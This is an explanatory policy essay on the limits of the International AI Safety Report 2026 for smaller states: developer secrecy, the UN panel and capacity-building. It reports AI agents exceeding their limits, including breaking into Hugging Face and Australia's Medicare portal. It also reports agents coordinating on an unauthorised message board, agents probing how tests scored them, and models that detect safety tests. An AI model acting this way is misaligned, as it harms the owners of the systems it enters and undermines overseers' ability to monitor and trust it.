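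The 2026 edition's sentence in the row on loss of control may still be correct, because Bengio and colleagues use the term for AI that operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The incidents in Bengio's speech probably include one in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cyber security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. People evidently regained control, but an official who found the 2026 edition's sentence reassuring in February has good reason to be less reassured now.

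### Findings that have lasted

The 2026 edition's warnings about testing have held up much better than its test results. Bengio and colleagues argued that benchmark scores often overstate how useful AI is in practice, and this still applies to newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that scored highest on its index.

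METR found a similar gap when it added tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. There is no equally quick way to check whether a research idea or a new school policy is good.

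The warning that models can recognise safety tests has become more important. In early December 2026 the news feed AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* carried a report from The Decoder that OpenAI's newer models detect safety tests more often and adapt their answers. The same item said that Britain's institute had warned policymakers that methods for monitoring AI are advancing too slowly to keep up with the models. METR's researchers have trouble even with ordinary ability tests. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

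Governments also still face the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early and waiting, and nothing that happened in 2026 made that choice easier. Xinhua reported that the UN Scientific Panel, in a press release for its preliminary report in July 2026, warned that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed. The warning is hardly independent confirmation, since Bengio co-chairs the panel.

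Findings about institutions age more slowly because institutions change more slowly than AI systems do. A statement about the best AI system can soon be out of date, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 just two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The finding that developers have incentives to keep information private will hold until those incentives change for most of them, which would probably take new laws, lawsuits or different demands from customers. Public institutions are also slow to change, even when models improve quickly. Bengio and colleagues estimate that medical AI that matches human diagnostic accuracy in research often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and staff training.

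Findings about institutions can still go out of date suddenly. The International AI Safety Report described most risk management as voluntary and counted twelve companies that had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. One parliamentary vote in a large country could make the description wrong, and the count could change as soon as another company publishes a framework. An official can safely reuse the edition's explanation of why voluntary commitments are weak, but should check which rules are in force before quoting it on the law.

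### What the Key Updates added

The Report's team has tried to reduce the delay by issuing Key Updates between full editions. The first came out on 15 October 2025, according to the Australian government's page *First key update* (2025), more than eight months after the January edition. The second followed on 25 November, by the date on the companion page, *Second key update* (2025).

Much of the first update explained why AI had improved so quickly. Developers had previously made most of their gains by building larger models. In 2025 many of the biggest gains came from training models to work through problems step by step, and from giving them more computing power while they answered. The length of tasks that models could complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people, rose from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems,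 the best models went from solving almost none at the start of 2024 to about 40% late that year and over 60% in 2025. The update also included a reason for caution that a company might have left out. One analysis found that models' answers overlapped word for word with the benchmark by up to 35%, against 18% for similar coding tasks, a sign that the models had memorised some of the problems during training.

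The second Key Update, on safeguards, reported that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still defeat models' protections about half the time. It also cited research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could make it misbehave in response to particular prompts. More encouragingly, the number of companies with published safety frameworks had more than doubled during the year. A regulator with little technical staff could use these findings to question a supplier who promised that a chatbot was secure, for example.

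Both Key Updates were useful, but they came late in the gap between editions. After the January 2025 edition, governments received nothing new from the team until the first Key Update in mid-October, about 16 weeks before the 2026 edition. The second came only ten weeks before that edition. A Key Update in June would have done more to keep the evidence current.

The Key Updates were quicker to produce partly because fewer people reviewed them. Besides the usual panel and senior advisers, the acknowledgements name five people who commented on the first update's content and three who commented on the second's. The 2026 edition lists companies and civil society organisations as reviewers, but neither update does. A smaller review is reasonable for a short report on a fast-moving subject, though it makes a mistake like the one about the 77% of software vulnerabilities even more likely to get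 through.

No third Key Update seems to have appeared since February 2026. The Australian government's pages, updated on 1 June, still describe a series of two, and October and November passed without updates like those of the previous autumn. The team does not appear to have explained why, though drafting the next edition or Bengio's work for the UN panel may have taken up its time. Officials most needed the Key Updates that year, because time horizons, scores on freelance work and results on the British cyber tests all changed greatly after February, but the team published no reviewed account of these changes.

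Governments have had two partial substitutes for the Report, both involving Bengio. The UN panel's preliminary report is five months newer than the 2026 edition and covers more subjects. Bengio's speech to the Security Council is newer still and came about two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. But a speech has no reference list, and no panel of nominees checks it. Bengio also used the speech to urge the Council to act, which he isn't allowed to do in the Report.

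Stephen Casper of the writing team has spoken of a 2027 edition, but the team does not seem to have announced a date, a scope or a cut-off. If the team keeps to the same timetable, it will have stopped taking new evidence at the end of November 2026. The British institute's result of 1 December would then miss the cut-off by a day, and governments might not read about it in a full edition until 2028.

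## What developers know that is never published

Developers know what data they used to train a model, what safety problems came up along the way and how the model did on internal tests, but much of that stays inside the company. The International AI Safety Report can cite only what companies and researchers have published, so more frequent editions would not reveal this information. In the 2026 edition's chapter on risk management, Bengio and colleagues treat this lack of disclosure as a separate problem from gaps in the science.

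### Data, money and internal models

Companies usually reveal little about their training data. They have legitimate reasons, such as protecting their intellectual property and the security of their models, but secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted material. The data matters for safety too. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that filtering training data can keep a model from learning about biological threats. A health ministry buying a chatbot might well want to know whether the developer did this, and how thoroughly.

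Data may also account for much of the progress in AI. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over that period, and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the same is true at the frontier, outsiders know very little about the main source of progress.

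The result may not hold at frontier scale, because the largest experiments used only 10^19 arithmetic operations. Frontier models are trained with roughly 10^26, ten million times more. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some improvements help very little in small experiments and a great deal in large ones, so researchers with small budgets can miss them. He guesses that AI companies measure their own progress every few months, and he asks them to publish the data. Davidson was in the writing group for the 2026 edition of the Report, but he still has to guess at things that company staff can look up.

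Few outsiders could afford to learn what developers know by training leading models themselves. Bengio and colleagues write that the cost of developing these models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that at this rate the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. No university can repeat a run at that price to see whether different choices would have made the model safer.

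Bengio and colleagues mention internal models in a single sentence, noting that leading companies have more capable systems than the public does. Readers couldn't tell how large the gap was. They got some indication in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. The charts end with three unreleased models from August, September and November, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released.

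Kaplan remarked that "labs rarely share this kind of data" in a reply to OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published a similar curve in November. The charts are useful because they confirm that the gap exists and give some idea of its size. But a government can't work out from a score what the model could do to its power grid.

### Weaknesses in encryption

On 2 December 2026, three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the NSA called the same discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice that day, and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

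Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Outsiders therefore know that the US government was told before they were, but not how many weeks or months before. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the companies and the administration coordinating to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings.

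The Record reported that the US had also briefed Britain's cyber security agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. A government without such a relationship with the US had to judge the danger from two American notices that seemed to contradict each other.

The companies had good reason to keep the details private, since publishing a method of attack would help attackers. The most important advice, to move to the newer US encryption standards, doesn't depend on those details. These standards are designed to resist quantum computers, and they use different mathematics that doesn't share the weaknesses, so a ministry in Nairobi can start moving its systems now. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027. But the ministry can't tell which of its systems to move first, because that depends on which algorithms are weak.

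Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, which made them safe to publish. If developers keep to this pattern, the Report will have full details of fairly harmless discoveries and only short statements about serious ones.

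### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister later tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, the agent turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

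| Date in 2026 | Who knew | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal, apparently unnoticed | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
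| 23 September | The prime minister discloses it at the United Nations | 96 |

OpenAI's security team found the breach only when it went back over billions of agent runs, so for some weeks of those 83 days probably nobody knew about it, although OpenAI had records of the run and the portal was an Australian government system. The company then took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia, and it wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia opened the email about a day and a half later. Another week passed before Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach.

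Australia did not get the news any sooner for having a nominee on the Report's panel, an AI safety institute and good relations with the United States.

According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), OpenAI said the breach happened during training and involved an internal model that lacked the safeguards on its public products. The Report's usual sources cover this kind of event poorly, because system cards and most outside tests come only at or after a model's release.

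### What Washington sees first

The other two cases from 2026 concern the US government's privileged position. In July, at the US government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners at first. A later model, Astra, had reached what OpenAI calls a "critical" threshold in cyber security, so the company planned to release it broadly but initially limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

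A staged release can give defenders a head start, but only those on the early-access list. A national cyber agency that isn't on the list first encounters the new abilities at the same time as the general public, including attackers. This kind of gap is temporary, because once the model is on general sale, independent evaluators can test it and the Report can cite their results.

In August the White House withheld its framework for evaluating frontier capabilities from publication. An official in Brasília who hears that the US government has examined a model therefore can't tell what the examiners looked for or which results would have worried them. Greater openness from developers wouldn't solve this, because the framework belongs to a government. The official also can't ask about it informally through the Report's panel, because the panel no longer has an American nominee.

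### When outsiders estimate what companies know

Outside researchers estimate the computing power used to train a model from clues such as the hardware a company owns and how long it probably spent on training. In his December article, Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Anthropic's models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. Anthropic's chief architect added that many took far fewer, according to 机器之心.

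Several figures in the 2026 edition depend on such estimates. The table shows how each would change if the estimates of computing power were too high.

| Figure in the 2026 edition | How it depends on computing power | Effect of an overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training costs of selected models, from Epoch AI | Computing power is a large part of the cost | Costs look too high |
| Costs growing 3.5-fold a year and passing $1 billion by 2027 | Extends past cost estimates | The $1 billion date comes too early |
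| Growth in training compute by 2030, 125-fold or 3,000-fold | Extends past growth of about fivefold a year | Growth looks too fast if the error has increased over time |
| Algorithms becoming two to six times more efficient each year | Compares models' results with the computing power they needed | Progress looks too slow if the error has increased over time |
| 64.5% of notable models coming from the United States | A training cost above $1 million is one of five ways to qualify | Almost none |

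Kaplan's correction doesn't show that any of these figures is wrong, because it concerns one company and the 2026 models are newer than the edition's evidence. Some possible errors would also matter little. If cost estimates were three times too high, for example, costs growing 3.5-fold a year would make up the difference in less than eleven months, so the first billion-dollar run would come in 2028 instead of 2027.

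The estimate of algorithmic progress is more vulnerable, because a mistake about computing power can cause gains from better engineering to be credited to greater computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study by Epoch AI with funding from Google DeepMind, found faster gains in efficiency than earlier work had. Its corresponding author, Anson Ho, was in the Report's 2026 writing group, but his expertise in these estimates can't replace the companies' own figures.

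Errors of this kind can affect policy. A government might decide against training its own model because the Report's cost figures make a frontier model look unaffordable, even though a good model would have cost less than it thought. Bengio and colleagues also note that some rules use computing power to decide which models must meet extra requirements. California's 2025 law on frontier AI set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below it. If a smaller state copied that threshold, its law would cover fewer models than it expected.

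backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a similar conclusion about international agreements that would control AI by monitoring large computing clusters. The post adds that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, which closes one possible loophole. In a reply, another user points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic could settle the question with one table, but outsiders can only go on estimating.

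### What reaches the public record

The public nevertheless learned a good deal about frontier developers in 2026, some of it embarrassing to them. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI had admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models from breaking into Hugging Face. METR investigated the same incident, examining the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test calculated their scores. Hugging Face could hardly have discovered that aim from its own records.

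The Medicare case also left an extensive public record. OpenAI apologised and gave its own account in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* describes the company's chief strategy officer appearing before a parliamentary committee, as Anthropic also did. The emails came out because a senator asked for them. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, lists the breach as incident 1707. Australia, which has no frontier lab, produced much of this record, and Bengio's team can cite all of it in its next edition.

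System cards can be detailed and frank about a company's tests, but they give the developer's own judgement of whether the remaining danger is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues write that there is no established way to validate that judgement before release. A government can read the reasons for a decision but cannot tell whether a different company or a regulator would have made the same one.

New laws will probably make some disclosure compulsory. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the EU and the United States have called for and begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, published safety protocols, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. The researchers expect these measures to produce more evidence, but are unsure how useful they will be because they are so new.

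Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office and may have to publish a summary at most. Ireland and Spain therefore belong to a union whose officials can read the full reports, while Kenya and Chile, like the Report's writers, have only what the companies publish. A disclosure law can thus greatly improve what a regulator knows while adding almost nothing that the Report can cite.

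When a disclosure rule applies also matters. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered the agent in the Medicare case. A duty to report serious incidents during training would have covered it, but only from the day OpenAI noticed the breach.

Disclosure has so far worked best for incidents that harmed somebody outside the company. Hugging Face and Services Australia could examine their own systems, and the Australian parliament could demand answers. Disclosure has worked worst for training data and the abilities of internal models, where outsiders have little to examine and the main new evidence is the loss curves that the two companies disclosed voluntarily. If an internal model misbehaves without affecting anyone else's computers, the Report can cover it only if the developer notices and decides to publish, an employee speaks up, or a regulator finds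 out and makes it public.

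## What smaller states do with the report and what else they ask for

It is hard to tell whether governments act on the International AI Safety Report. A ministry may cite the Report in a strategy it had already settled, or change its mind because of a finding without citing it. The best evidence of influence would be a decision that refers to a particular finding and would probably have gone the other way without it.

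### Citing the Report and acting on it

Australia is unusually open about its part in the Report. On its page about the 2026 edition, the Australian government briefly summarises the findings and names four local organisations that contributed, including the Gradient Institute and Good Ancestors Policy. It concludes that developers, researchers and policymakers need to adopt "appropriate risk management practices". It doesn't mention any law, budget or guidance that follows from the findings, so the page is evidence only that Australia publicises the Report.

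Singapore has built a research agenda on the Report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), presented in July 2026, describes the agenda as a "complement to the International AI Safety Report". The Report identifies gaps in the evidence, and the Consensus lists research that could fill them. Its contributors, more than 100 people from 13 countries, also sort the list by policy area, which is helpful for a small regulator. For example, they judge that the science on AI-generated sexual abuse images is fairly mature and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. A regulator who accepts this would spend money on enforcement before research. On biological weapons, the contributors still want basic studies of how much a model helps an attacker.

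But people who worked on the Report also did much of this work. Bengio sat on the steering committee, Stephen Casper was a lead writer and Stephen Clare contributed. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also took part. Singapore's government evidently valued the Report enough to organise a conference and an agenda around it, but the agenda isn't evidence that a ministry changed its policy after reading the Report.

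India hosted the summit for which the 2026 edition of the report appeared. Its minister wrote a foreword to the report, and an official from his ministry contributed to Singapore's agenda. The summit declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) begins with the hope that all humanity will share AI's benefits, and it lists developing people's skills and widening access to AI ahead of trustworthy AI. These are reasonable priorities for India, but a government could hold them without having read anything about frontier risks.

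Kenya and Chile also have nominees on the Report's panel, but some of their most visible moves in 2026 were on matters other than the Report. In September, Kenya's president signed an international call for control of frontier AI. Chile joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Barbados has no nominee, but its parliament sent delegates to a Caribbean workshop organised by UNESCO and CPA UK, the British branch of an association of Commonwealth parliaments. The delegates agreed to train members and staff to use AI and understand its risks.

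The most specific accounts of the Report's influence concern California and China, which do have frontier developers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July discussion among policy specialists. According to the summary, the incident-reporting rules in California's frontier AI law, SB 53, draw partly on the Report. Participants also said that the Report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law.

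The speakers were anonymous, and the three categories are general enough that lawmakers could have found them elsewhere. If the speakers are right, though, the Report has helped officials in Sacramento and Beijing more than one would expect from its free distribution to smaller states. Smaller states may benefit indirectly, because a Californian rule can lead to the disclosure of information that officials in Santiago or Nairobi have no power to demand.

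### The case for a different kind of help

In 2026, many governments asked for capacity-building, which means developing the staff, computers, data and institutions that a country needs to use and control AI. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that July, after six months of consultations that drew over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

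The difference suggests a third view of the Report, besides the views that it gives smaller states an independent picture and that it passes on developers' evidence late. On this view, smaller states need something other than a review of the evidence. A health minister in a small country, for example, already has plenty of expert warnings. She lacks people who can test the chatbot her hospitals want to buy, a right to inspect it, and any say in the rules its maker follows, and even a perfect review of frontier risks would not give her these.

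The figures on participation support her complaint. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), usually called the UN Scientific Panel, cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva meeting had never taken part in a discussion on AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The Report's panel has nominees from 29 countries, so it could not have included most of these countries.

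Local conditions matter at least as much. The UN panel found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English, and that safeguards may not fit the way people misuse AI locally. Its example is a mobile money scam in East Africa that uses a local language. A safety filter tested mainly on English requests might well miss it.

Good evidence from one country may not apply in another. In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The UN panel takes this as a sign that the same technology has different results under different institutions. A labour ministry in Senegal would be guessing if it used either figure or their average.

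A smaller state can also test models in a local language without asking a developer. A university team could write a few hundred requests about fraud, medicines and self-harm, have native speakers translate them and adapt them to local habits, and give both versions to a commercially available model. The speakers would then mark which answers were dangerous. If the model refused 95% of the harmful requests in English but only 70% in Wolof, the ministry would have a finding that no system card is likely to contain. The UN panel cites an estimate that more than 1,000 of the world's more than 7,000 spoken languages now have the digital foundations for this kind of work.

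### Bridgetown and the September call

Leaders of smaller states have made these demands publicly. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at that year's General Assembly, up from three in 2017.

On 21 September, leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries issued a joint call with the President of the European Commission. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the full text. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the number of countries as 21. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region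 has access to "trusted evaluation".

Finally, they ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds. This is much weaker than demanding a UN watchdog, because a government could sign it and explore the idea for several years without creating anything.

Ten of the 20 original signatories have their own nominee on the Report's panel (Australia, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates). These ten governments still wanted independent evaluation and verification as well. The signatories without a nominee include Norway, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Moldova. The signatories mention warnings from "leading scientists and executives" but don't cite the Report. The United States, China and Britain, where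 the leading developers have their headquarters, are not among the original signatories.

Two months later, Barbados and the UN hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (Tan, 2026). Tan reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that a country can't protect its people if it can't understand and regulate AI systems. Guterres called for talks on a common framework for managing AI risks, with shared approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that can't afford to put these into practice.

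Guterres wants the framework within a year, but he leaves office at the end of December. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's Call to Action urges governments, companies, lenders and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI processors, so that countries could share hardware they could not easily buy alone.

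Asked whether her government should be able to cut off access to a frontier lab's models in an emergency, Mottley said yes, and that this "kill switch" should be a condition of the sale. She also agreed that a lab should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados.

In June 2026, a US export-control order forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days, according to Tucker and colleagues. Customers in Bridgetown had no say in when the models went off or came back. In July, many members of Pax Silica were still seeking reassurance about access to American models, Tanner and colleagues write. A ministry that depends on a foreign model therefore has reason to worry about sudden loss of service as well as misuse, and a better description of the model's dangers doesn't protect it from either.

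### Where the third view falls short

Mottley's switch would solve only part of her problem. Barbados doesn't need a treaty to put a right to stop an agent in its own contracts. But an agent that attacked a Barbadian bank would probably be working for someone else, so ending a Barbadian contract wouldn't stop it. OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal during training, and cancelling every Australian ChatGPT subscription wouldn't have stopped it.

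Capacity-building can also increase a country's dependence on developers. Microsoft's Brad Smith told the Bridgetown summit by video that AI needed to spread faster, especially in the global South. Microsoft would presumably sell some of that AI. A programme that paid for subscriptions and cloud credits would count as investment in capacity, but it wouldn't help the ministry test what it had bought. Shared regional processors and training for testers would do more for the country's independence, though they are harder to publicise.

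Local testers also need a review of the evidence, which the third view is too quick to treat as a luxury, to decide what to look for. A team in Kampala that hadn't read the Report's warnings about testing, for instance, might not know that models can sometimes distinguish tests from ordinary use, and might spend its grant on a test that other researchers already know to be misleading. Some dangers can't be studied locally at all. A model that helps someone make a pathogen endangers Uganda wherever that person lives, but Ugandan testers don't have a version of the model without safeguards.

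The third view explains well what the Report can't give smaller states, but it is a weaker argument for doing without the Report. Verification needs the consent of developers or of the governments that regulate them. The United States attended the Geneva dialogue only at working level, and its representative emphasised adoption and growth. Until that changes, the signatories of the September call can improve their own testing much faster than they can gain access to any developer's internal models.

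### The UN panel beside the Report

The UN Scientific Panel, which the General Assembly created in 2025, might seem to offer smaller states the seat they want. Its 40 members write its reports, whereas governments' nominees to the Report's panel only comment on drafts.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandate | A statement by the host of the 2023 Bletchley summit | A General Assembly resolution of 2025 |
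| Writers | A team that the Chair selects | The panel's 40 members |
| Countries represented | 29, through nominees who comment | 37, by the members' nationality |
| African countries among them | 3 | 8 |
| Scope | Emerging risks at the frontier | Seven domains, including benefits, the environment and human rights |
| Length of latest report | Long, with 1,451 references | 46 pages before the references |
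| Policy recommendations | None | None |
| Power to demand unpublished information | None | None |
| Next full report | Expected in 2027, no date announced | Due for a meeting in New York in May 2027 |

The UN panel's membership is broader than that of the Report's panel. It includes scientists from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, and the small Caribbean state of Saint Kitts and Nevis. However, Kenya and Rwanda have nominees on the Report's panel and no nationals on the UN's.

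Members of the UN panel serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments. Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that the bloc of developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and more influence over nominations, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. As a result, Burkina Faso has a scientist on the panel, but its government has no vote on the text. This probably makes the panel's findings more credible, but it gives developing countries less influence than they asked for.

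The UN panel's preliminary report covers more topics than the Report but in less depth, with about three pages for security, computer systems and the environment combined. An official who wants to understand biological risks will get much more from the Report, while one drafting a policy on children's rights or farming will do better with the UN panel. Tucker and colleagues complain that even the UN panel emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and covered the everyday harms of existing systems in much less depth. If they are right, smaller states could end up with two reviews that have similar priorities, which would be less surprising given that Bengio leads one and co-leads the other.

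The UN panel's figures are newer than the Report's. In the 2026 edition, experts gave a median forecast of 75% for the best score by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The UN panel reported in July that the best score had already reached 88%. It also counted 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025 (55% of the total), 35 from China (33%) and 13 from everywhere else (12%). In the Report's figures for 2024, the United States had 64.5% and China 24.2%. If the two counts used the same method, China's share rose considerably in a year, while the share from everywhere else hardly rose.

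Between annual reports, the UN panel issues short thematic briefs. The day before the Bridgetown summit, it released one on building AI capacity, which highlights the value of countries testing AI in their own languages. These briefs have a similar purpose to the Report's Key Updates, and officials who have been waiting since February for a third Key Update can read them in the meantime.

### Whether the UN panel sees more

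Like the Report, the UN panel's preliminary report relies on published studies and public data, such as the test scores that Epoch AI collects. The panel, which itself depends on what developers disclose, writes that government experts on safety testing mainly receive "the testing data that developers choose to share", and that without independent assessment the public depends largely on developers' goodwill.

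UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* explains that the panel isn't a regulator and won't set rules or enforce standards. Both the panel and Bengio's other team, which writes the International AI Safety Report, can ask a company for its internal test results, but the company can refuse. The two panel members who work for Google DeepMind and Microsoft may know things that outsiders don't, but a scientific report can't rely on information they aren't free to publish.

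The panel can't tell governments what to do about the gap, either. Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) quotes Bengio's worry that recommendations would politicise the work and "pollute" the panel's ability to provide evidence. Leaving recommendations to governments is sensible when they have their own policy staff to write them, but a ministry with two people working on AI gets no recommendations from either body.

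An institution like the one in the September call could learn more, because its inspectors might see test results that companies don't publish. It would then have to decide who else may see them. If it shared them with all members, companies would worry about leaks to competitors and hostile states. If it published only a conclusion such as "adequate safeguards", Barbados would be trusting the inspectors instead of the company. That would still be an improvement, provided the inspectors didn't depend on the company for money or continued access.

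### One claim, followed to its source

Suppose an official at the tax agency in Bridgetown has a backlog of small software repairs that each take a programmer about half an hour. She reads in the opening pages of the 2026 edition that AI agents can "reliably" finish some programming jobs of that length, and wonders whether to use one on the backlog.

She starts by following the citation in the main text to METR's 2025 study. The reference has no asterisk, and METR ran the tests itself. So far, the claim looks more reliable than one from a supplier's brochure.

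Then she applies "reliably", meaning an 80% success rate, to her agency's repairs. Out of 200 a year, about 40 would fail. If a larger change needed three repairs in a row to work, and their chances were independent, it would succeed only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

Next, she considers the date. The evidence is at least a year old, so she looks for anything newer and finds estimates that differ enormously. The two trend figures in the table project the half-hour result twelve months ahead, using the UN panel's statement that task length has been doubling every four to seven months.

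| Evidence | Task length at 80% success |
| --- | --- |
| METR's result in the 2026 edition | About 30 minutes |
| Trend to late 2026, doubling every seven months | About 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Trend to late 2026, doubling every four months | 4 hours |
| Naam's converted estimate for September 2026 | 26.7 hours |
| Estimate from OpenAI staff's own use | About 12 minutes |
| Estimate from Google staff's own use | About 9 minutes |

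The UN panel's figure adds little independent evidence, because the "one study" behind it is very likely METR's too. The long estimates come from tidy test tasks and the short ones from companies' daily work. Her backlog is daily work in old code, and it involves Barbadian tax rules that few models will have had much training data on. She can't find out which row applies by reading more.

She can find out with a small test. Her staff pick 20 repairs they finished last year, restore a copy of the software from before each one, replace the taxpayers' records with invented ones, and have an agent attempt the same repair. A programmer then compares the agent's version with the original, without knowing which is which, and notes how long the check took.

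If the agent succeeds at 16 of the 20 tasks, it matches the Report's 80%, but with so few tasks its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. With 80 successes out of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. The larger test is worth running if a bad repair could result in thousands of wrong tax bills.

The checking time may matter more than the success rate. When the agent fails, a programmer must still do the half-hour repair by hand, which adds an average of six minutes per job at a 20% failure rate. The agent therefore saves staff time only if checking takes less than 24 minutes and catches every failure. A ten-minute check would cut the work from 30 minutes to 16, while a 25-minute check would increase it to 31.

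If the test goes well, she can let the agent draft repairs, keep a programmer responsible for approving each one, and insist on a contract that lets the agency stop at once. She should repeat the test when the supplier changes the model, and publish the results, including failures. The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites a study of public-sector programmers by Singapore's government technology agency, and a later edition could just as easily cite one from Barbados.
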